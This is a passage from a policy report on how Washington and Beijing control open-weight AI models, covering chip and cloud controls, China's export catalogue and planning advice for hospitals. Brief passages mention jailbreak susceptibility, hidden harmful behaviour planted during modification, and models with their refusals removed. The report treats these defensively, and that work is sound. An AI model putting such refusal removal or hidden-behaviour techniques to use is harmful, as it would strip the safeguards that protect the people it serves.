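Also in July, APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies that includes the United States and China, issued the Chengdu Statement. APEC commitments are voluntary, so the statement could not require either government to change its rules on open weights.

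### What Washington has decided since

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the predicted listings had not come by mid-October. On 18 November, a Reuters story in ChinaTechNews, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), reported that officials had still "stopped short" of punishing Chinese AI companies. The administration was instead considering a rule requiring American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It hoped to discourage this use without angering industry or Beijing.

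The main new restriction is a Commerce Department rule that, since 19 November, has required licences for some uses of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power on chips they are not allowed to import.

Congress is considering tougher measures. In April, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed that the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models and consider sanctioning them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes another bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Lawmakers have also proposed limiting what the government may buy.

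### Where governments can still exert control

| Control point | What it can stop or slow | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Training of later models, and large-scale use of existing ones | Use of published weights on hardware people already have |
| Cloud computing | Chinese developers' use of American chips abroad, and sales of a named model by law-abiding hosts | Private use of a copied model on a rented machine |
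| Hosting sites | Easy downloads | Copies on other sites and private disks |
| Government purchasing | Use by agencies and their suppliers | Use by everyone else |
| Named companies | Trade between those companies and American firms | Downloads of weights already published |

Controls on chips and cloud computing are the most useful against open weights because they affect models that do not yet exist. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but a new rule could delay it into 2027.

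A slower schedule lengthens the capability lag. Let L be a developer's lag on the day it releases a model, and I the number of months between its releases. If closed models improve steadily,

$$\text{average lag} = L + \frac{I}{2}$$

If a developer's models lag by four months at release, releasing one a year instead of two raises the average lag from seven months to ten. Defenders would gain less if another developer released a model in between, but the chip rule also affects Moonshot's Chinese rivals.

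Restricted chips still reach China despite the controls. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*, a 2026 commentary in ChinaTechNews, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion. Chinese developers can also make better use of the chips they have. In November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models three or four times its size.

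A shortage of chips may even encourage Chinese companies to publish their weights. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China has 5% of America's computing power. Publishing a model lets developers elsewhere improve it and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to run it. The chipmakers' work is valuable because, according to Liang, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Chip controls might therefore lead to fewer and weaker Chinese models, but also make those models more likely to be open.

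The US government can tell American cloud companies to stop selling access to K3. Since few customers can run K3 themselves, many would have to switch to another model. One proposal mentioned in Lawfare would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A ransomware gang could still download the weights from a foreign site and rent machines without telling the owner what it planned to run. To prevent this, cloud companies would have to inspect their customers' work, which would worry businesses that use open models to keep their data private.

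**Government purchasing.** A government has the most authority over its own purchases. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Agencies could not buy software built on these models. They would also have to remove any models they already use, which would first require finding them. Reuters reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

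A section of the Senate's draft defence bill would ban the Pentagon from using models from about ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Zhou explains that the ban also covers models "substantially derived" from theirs through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. The meaning of "substantially" could determine whether the Pentagon may buy Thinking Machines' Inkling, which was trained partly on the output of one of Moonshot's Kimi models. Officials would often have to trust what a supplier told them about which models its own was derived from.

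Adding a Chinese laboratory to the US Entity List may not block American access to its technology, although ChinaTechNews writes that it effectively would. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, is already on the list, yet Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 in July and anyone can download GLM-5.3. Financial sanctions could go further by preventing Microsoft or Amazon from paying Moonshot a share of their K3 revenue, but they would hurt the hosts that follow Moonshot's licence more than the people who ignore it.

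**Access to closed models.** American companies themselves control access to the answers that distillation requires. In October Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut by 90% to 99% the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract from Claude, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. The Business Times reports that such safeguards helped delay GLM-5.5, which suggests that they slow copying.

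Anthropic admits that the safeguards cost it revenue and may disrupt honest customers. It also wants other American suppliers to adopt similar safeguards, since copiers could otherwise move to a less protected service. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that these defences reduce the need for immediate government action. However, the defences address theft and would do nothing about a dangerous open model that a company had trained without copying another model.

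### The rule that would have licensed closed weights

The Biden administration's January 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted all open-weight models.

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that a company building a closed model on an open one needed a licence under the rule only if its additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the model's total, whichever was higher. For example, if the open model had been trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, a company that added 5 × 10^25 would not need a licence, because its addition would be 20% of the total. If it added 10^26, it would need one, because its share would be a third.

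The rule also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open-weight model, following the logic of marginal risk. Each stronger open model, including a Chinese one, could therefore have freed some American closed models from control.

The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang found in August that nothing had replaced it. The June order to Anthropic therefore needed another legal basis. Harvard Law Review questions whether giving someone access to a model on an American server counts as an export at all. Whatever courts decide, the order offers no ready way to control weights a foreign company has already published.

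### China's graded controls

Beijing supports open weights partly because they free Chinese ministries and banks from foreign suppliers. Open models also help Chinese companies win trust abroad. Li Zixuan of Zhipu said American customers "just don't accept your API", so the company had to publish weights to enter their market.

Beijing also loses some control when models are published, and Chinese scholars have proposed tiered governance to limit the loss. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would only have to register basic open-source technology, while frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology vital to national security would generally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological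 or chemical weapons.

In October the government proposed a milder measure. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Notice No. 48, 2026), the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology listed 40 technologies to add to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xie and Huang (2026) explain how the Ministry of Commerce would treat different ways of taking a model abroad.

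| Way of sending AI technology abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls on exporting large models |
| Technology already public through open source or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence or similar, with near-immediate clearance |
| Installing a restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Export control, with an automatic licence possible |
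| Installing a restricted model elsewhere abroad | Export control |
| Prohibited technology | No export |

China prohibits the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibition also covers agents that serve national defence and the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. Technology that helps people find software flaws is only restricted.

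This is an odd way to control a technology that nobody can take back once it is published. A company might wait for a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, yet get clearance almost at once to publish it to the whole world. The draft makes more sense as a way to keep track of exports while protecting China's open-source industry, and it would give officials a process they could tighten later. Much depends on where they draw the line between a general model that happens to be good at hacking and prohibited malicious-code technology.

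Registration began on 16 October, before the catalogue was final. Exporters of the listed technologies must tell the ministry what they plan to send, who will receive it, where, for what purpose and at what price. These questions suit a sale to one customer better than a public download. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October.

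Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. No final catalogue had appeared publicly by early December, so the automatic licences remained a proposal while the duty to register stayed in force. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, which suggests that the interim system had not stopped open releases of frontier models.

### Whether to ban Chinese models

Supporters of tougher measures compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American telephone companies kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, fears that models could be even harder to remove. Companies can rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from.

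The committees also fear growing dependence. Chinese developers offer cheap models at a loss with state support, and new licences already require some large customers to negotiate terms. A ban now would cost less than one imposed after thousands more companies had built products on these models. If customers returned to American companies, a ban would also protect the income those companies need to train their next models.

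The comparison with Huawei is limited because Huawei could refuse to supply spare parts, whereas Moonshot cannot switch off a copy of K3 that an American company runs on its own machines. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through American providers, which keep its data separate. This protects the data but does not rule out harmful behaviour hidden in the weights, which the committees warn ordinary tests may miss.

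They also cite attacks on several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacks are evidence against open weights only if the attacker ran a downloaded copy, since DeepSeek also sells access online. Either way, barring American companies from using DeepSeek would not have protected the banks.

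A ban would also raise costs for companies that follow it. At the prices Fortune listed, a company that switched from K3 to Fable would pay more than three times as much for the same amount of output. Uren adds that American companies can have good security reasons to use Chinese models, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. The Chinese embassy in Washington has promised to safeguard Chinese companies' rights, and Beijing could retaliate by restricting technology that American companies need. Stout would abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims and do serious unintended harm.

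In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes the same mandatory safety tests for every model, wherever it comes from, as a middle course between a ban and no action. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also calls a ban a terrible idea but says open models should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk. The US government cannot make Moonshot test a model before publishing it in China, but it could bar American hosts from selling models that have not passed these tests. That would put some commercial pressure on Moonshot to cooperate.

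*Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) also rejects both a ban and inaction. Targeted restrictions seem easier to justify than a general ban, because a power company or a military supplier has more to lose from a hidden flaw than a restaurant that uses K3 to write menus. The disclosure rule under discussion would help officials learn where such models are used, though it is partly meant to embarrass the companies that use them.

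### Publishing better American models

The House committees' first recommendation is "Build the American Alternative". Restrictions on American open models would undermine that goal, according to Just Security, because governments and universities that cannot afford closed models would turn to Chinese ones. Nvidia has already invested about $800 million in Reflection, the developer of Beam.

A strong American open model would let companies leave Chinese suppliers without paying for a closed model. It would do less to prevent misuse, because criminals would choose whichever model was most useful once its safeguards were removed, even if a hospital might prefer the American one for having passed more safety tests. If the American model was also the most capable, publishing it would increase the risk of misuse. The case for American open models is strongest when they compete with Chinese ones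 on price, reliability and openness about training, and weaker when competing requires them to be the first to make a dangerous ability public.

### Countries that depend on either supplier

Most countries train no frontier models and have little say in these decisions. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Chinese models have spread quickly across Africa and Latin America. A broad American ban could put pressure on these users if their customers wanted to sell software to the US government.

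Lawfare contributors call it a fallacy that denying rivals access to the best models keeps the United States ahead. Closed American models can be shut down suddenly, as foreign users discovered in June. Open Chinese models avoid that risk, but future versions still depend on Beijing. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt them to "naturally accept" the standards that come with them. That gives those countries a reason to want American and European models as well.

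Some of these countries also sell computing power. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun to seek American clients to replace Chinese demand. These data centres lose business under the chip rule, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Such countries can also suffer from attacks with models they did not build, as the case of the South Korean banks shows. These countries have an interest in keeping ordinary models available and in limiting the few that would help attackers most.

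### What the two governments could agree

Neither government wants criminals to have powerful hacking tools. China's commerce ministry cited this concern as a reason for its draft catalogue and offered talks with other countries about the spread of AI technology and loss of control over it. American officials make similar arguments about Chinese open models. Both sides might therefore accept a narrow limit on the most dangerous releases while continuing to compete in other areas.

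For example, both governments could require a developer to withhold any model that can take over well-defended networks until defenders have had six months to use it. Such an agreement would be easier to monitor than many arms-control treaties in one respect, because everyone can see when a company publishes weights. But by the time anyone saw a breach, it would be irreversible. The two governments would also have to agree on tests beforehand, and each would worry that the other was using the delay to exploit the model in secret.

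The disputes over chips and distillation make this harder. China might ask for looser chip controls in return for withholding its companies' best models, while the United States sees those controls as its best way to slow the same companies down. As a modest first step, both governments could share the results of hacking tests and warn each other about unusually dangerous models. Neither would have to trust the other with its weights. If this worked, they could add a common waiting period and invite France and other countries with capable developers to join.

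## How users of open models can plan

Most firms, hospitals and city offices have no influence over what the US or Chinese government decides about AI models, but they can choose how much of their work depends on those decisions. Customers had no warning when a US order took Anthropic's two strongest models offline. The order reached the company at 5:21 in the afternoon on 12 June 2026 and did not affect its other models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. For two and a half weeks, customers whose software could switch to an older Claude model lost some quality, while those whose software worked only with Fable had no service.

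If a model runs on the user's own machine, the supplier cannot switch it off, raise its price or replace it with a version that behaves differently, but nobody is obliged to repair it.

Users may also never get the next version of an open model. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of Chinese open models, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) see no guarantee that Beijing will keep supporting open release. They think a serious accident or a national security threat could lead it to restrict publication quickly.

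Users get this independence only if they control the machine that runs the model. Huawei sells access to DeepSeek's models through its cloud in South Africa, and a customer there depends on Huawei instead of DeepSeek. This dependence is milder, since another host can run the same weights.

### Preparing a model for daily use

Running a model locally costs a lot at the start. If set-up costs S, the hosted service costs c a month and the local model costs r a month, the user recovers the money after

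$$\frac{S}{c - r} \text{ months}$$

A hypothetical hospital that spends €200,000 setting up an open model and cuts its monthly bill from €30,000 to €10,000 breaks even after ten months. A city office that now spends €8,000 a month would never break even, because running the model would also cost it €10,000 a month. This fits the reporting in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), where Iz Beltagy of Ai2 sees most interest from regulated firms that need to keep data in-house and from companies with enough traffic for costs to matter. Several of the managers Kulp interviewed in August were still experimenting.

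**Testing.** Two copies with the same name can behave differently if somebody has compressed one of them or changed its settings. The hospital should therefore test the exact files it will use, with its own instructions, on its own past cases. If n cases are a fair sample and none produces a serious error, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

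If a model makes no serious errors in 300 tests, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a hospital that uses it to write 20,000 discharge letters a year would get 200 with a serious error, so a doctor still has to read each one.

**Filters and monitoring.** A guard model is a separate program that screens requests and checks replies before anyone sees them. Criminals can leave it out, but the hospital has good reason to use one. The hospital may need the extra protection because, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as susceptible to jailbreaks as comparable American ones.

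The hospital should also log what the model does and block its outside connections. Weights are only numbers and cannot send data, but the software around them can. CSIRT-MU's *Warning*, from the security team of Masaryk University in Brno, points out that even a local model can leak data this way unless somebody blocks the traffic.

Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so the old test results do not apply to the new version. After training its model on discharge letters, the hospital should repeat all its tests, including those with hostile requests, even if the letters have clearly improved.

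The hospital needs its own copy of the weights, the software that runs them, the settings and the test results. It should also keep a copy of the licence, because terms change between versions. Alibaba limited some sizes of Qwen 2.5 to research use but released Qwen3 under a permissive licence, while Moonshot tightened its terms with Kimi K3.

Switching models is easiest when all of an organisation's software reaches them through one internal connection, so that staff can change the model without rewriting everything else. Staff also need a list of where each model is used. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to stop foreign employees from reaching a controlled model even indirectly, through internal tools that pass requests to it.

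A fallback also has to be affordable. Li (2026), in *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology, American startups are picking up the bill*, an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, reports that Lindy cut its running costs to a tenth when it left Claude for DeepSeek. Lindy has shown that it can switch models, but returning to Claude at the old prices would cost it ten times as much. Constantin (2026), in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, reports that nearly 200 American start-ups and other companies warned in July that a ban on Chinese open models would put hundreds of companies out of business. The signatories had an interest in opposing a ban, but it would be a real threat to a company with thin margins.

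Individuals need far less preparation. They mainly need to know whether they are using a company's app or a downloaded model, since both may have the same name. DeepSeek's app sends what they type to the company, while a model running on their own laptop doesn't have to send it anywhere. They should download the original developer's files where possible, because a stranger's copy may contain malware or hidden changes.

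### A hospital chooses between three models

Suppose a European hospital wants a model to draft discharge letters. It can rent an American closed model, or it can run a Chinese open-weight model or a weaker domestic open model on its own server. The domestic developer offers a contract to make repairs within a month. The table shows the share of drafts that doctors could use after light editing, one month after each event. All figures are invented, and 0% means the hospital has lost the model or had to turn it off.

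| What happens | American closed model | Chinese model, run locally | Domestic model, run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| The developer stops offering or publishing models | 0% | 90% | 75% |
| Researchers find a serious flaw | 95% | 0% | 75% |
| The hospital's government bans Chinese AI services but exempts local copies | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| The hospital's government bans Chinese weights too | 95% | 0% | 75% |
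| Washington cuts off foreign customers | 0% | 90% | 75% |

When researchers find a flaw, the closed supplier fixes it for all its customers. The Chinese developer in this example has moved on to a newer model and doesn't fix the old one, so the hospital stops using the old model. In practice, the hospital might instead block the flaw with a filter or pay a local firm to retrain the model.

Both kinds of ban on Chinese models resemble real measures. In July 2025, NÚKIB, the Czech cybersecurity agency, warned operators of important systems about DeepSeek's apps, websites and APIs (NÚKIB, 2025). It exempted DeepSeek's open-source models if they run locally and cannot contact the company's servers. The Czech government made the same exemption when it barred its ministries from using DeepSeek's products, and Charles University's *Warning relating to the use of certain “DeepSeek” products* applies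 the exemption to work devices. But the exemption requires publicly available source code, and developers differ in how much code they publish. A hospital should ask NÚKIB whether its model qualifies before relying on the exemption.

The American order against DeepSeek, which became public in October 2026, uses broader language. Federal civilian agencies must remove the company's products and also "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). That could plausibly include software built on downloaded weights. Agencies can request exceptions. The order does not bind private hospitals, but Zhou expects wider limits on government purchasing to lead some government suppliers to avoid Chinese models in the rest of their business.

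If the hospital can choose only one model and needs just 75% of drafts to be usable, it should choose the domestic one, which works in all six futures. The other two each fail in two. But if doctors save no time unless at least 80% of drafts are usable, the domestic model fails in all six futures and the other two are tied. The hospital should therefore decide what it needs before it compares suppliers. It can decide this separately for each task, since a model that is good enough for letters may be useless for spotting a rare disease.

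A better plan is to use one of the stronger models every day and keep the domestic one tested and ready.

| Daily model, with the domestic one in reserve | Usable drafts in the six futures, in the same order |
|---|---|
| American closed model | 95%, 75%, 95%, 95%, 95%, 75% |
| Chinese model, run locally | 90%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 75%, 90% |

With the reserve, the result never falls below 75%, and the choice of daily model matters much less. The Chinese model has a practical advantage because it can run on the server the hospital must own for the reserve anyway, which keeps patients' records in the building. A hospital that thinks its government is likely to ban Chinese weights might still prefer the closed model.

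The reserve is less secure than it looks in the table. The domestic developer could go bankrupt before somebody finds a flaw in its model, which would make the repair contract worthless. A "domestic" model may also have foreign origins, as with the one Singapore's national programme built on Alibaba's Qwen. A ban that covered modified versions could therefore remove the daily model and the reserve at once. The hospital should ask which model the domestic one was built on, and its doctors should still be able to write letters without any model.

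Governments are planning along similar lines. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a workshop held five days after the June order, expects countries to combine assured access to foreign models with domestic capacity in case access fails. The domestic capacity may be a modified foreign open model. The memo also finds that many countries have announced such projects without clear funding or the necessary technical skills, and often have not worked out which uses need a frontier model.

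### Publishing a modified model

Anyone who fine-tunes a model and uploads the result is supplying it to strangers. But hardly any independent developers change a model enough to take on a provider's duties under the EU's rules. According to Tse and colleagues, it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a model for a harmful purpose.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks of a downloaded model and specify prohibited uses. But Tse and colleagues report that the original model's restrictions on use often disappear when people upload modified versions.

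People who modify open models can document their changes without a law requiring it. The upload should name the exact base version, describe the training data, and include the original licence, safety test results from before and after the change, and an address for reporting flaws. This takes a few hours and saves later users from guessing. It matters more as more people modify a model, because Casper and colleagues warn that one person in a long chain of modifications can introduce a hidden harmful behaviour, making it hard to establish who is accountable.

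Some modified models should stay private. If a hospital trains a model on patients' notes, the model may reproduce parts of them, so the hospital should not publish it without strong evidence that the model doesn't. A security researcher who has removed a model's refusals can share it with a few colleagues first.

### What hosting sites can remove

Companies that run open models for paying customers can regain some of the control the developer gave up by checking who their customers are, watching for abuse and closing accounts. Sites that only offer downloads, as Hugging Face mostly does, can't see how models are used afterwards, so they have to act when somebody uploads a model or asks to download it.

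Such a site can remove a dangerous version, require users to identify themselves before downloading it, or leave it out of search results. Speed makes a great difference. Suppose each person who downloads a dangerous version has an independent 1% chance of uploading it somewhere else. If the site removes it after n downloads, the chance that no copy reappears is

$$0.99^n$$

That chance is about 61% after 50 downloads and practically zero after 1,000. The 1% is invented, but the example suggests that a site could gain more by holding back risky uploads for a short check than by removing them a week later. Sites could not closely examine hundreds of thousands of modified models, so they would have to choose which ones to check, for example by starting with those described as never refusing.

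Uploaders can get past a simple block by renaming a file or altering it slightly, and they can move to another site. Hosting sites could make removal more effective by sharing lists of the versions they have removed and why. Mistaken listings would spread just as fast, so uploaders need a way to appeal.

Removal can also disrupt honest users. Some software downloads its model from a hosting site every time it starts, so a removal could stop a clinic's system the next morning. A system with its own copy of the model would keep working, but the clinic might never learn that the site removed the model because of a serious flaw. Hosting sites should therefore replace removed files with a notice explaining which versions are affected, what is wrong with them and whether a repaired version exists.
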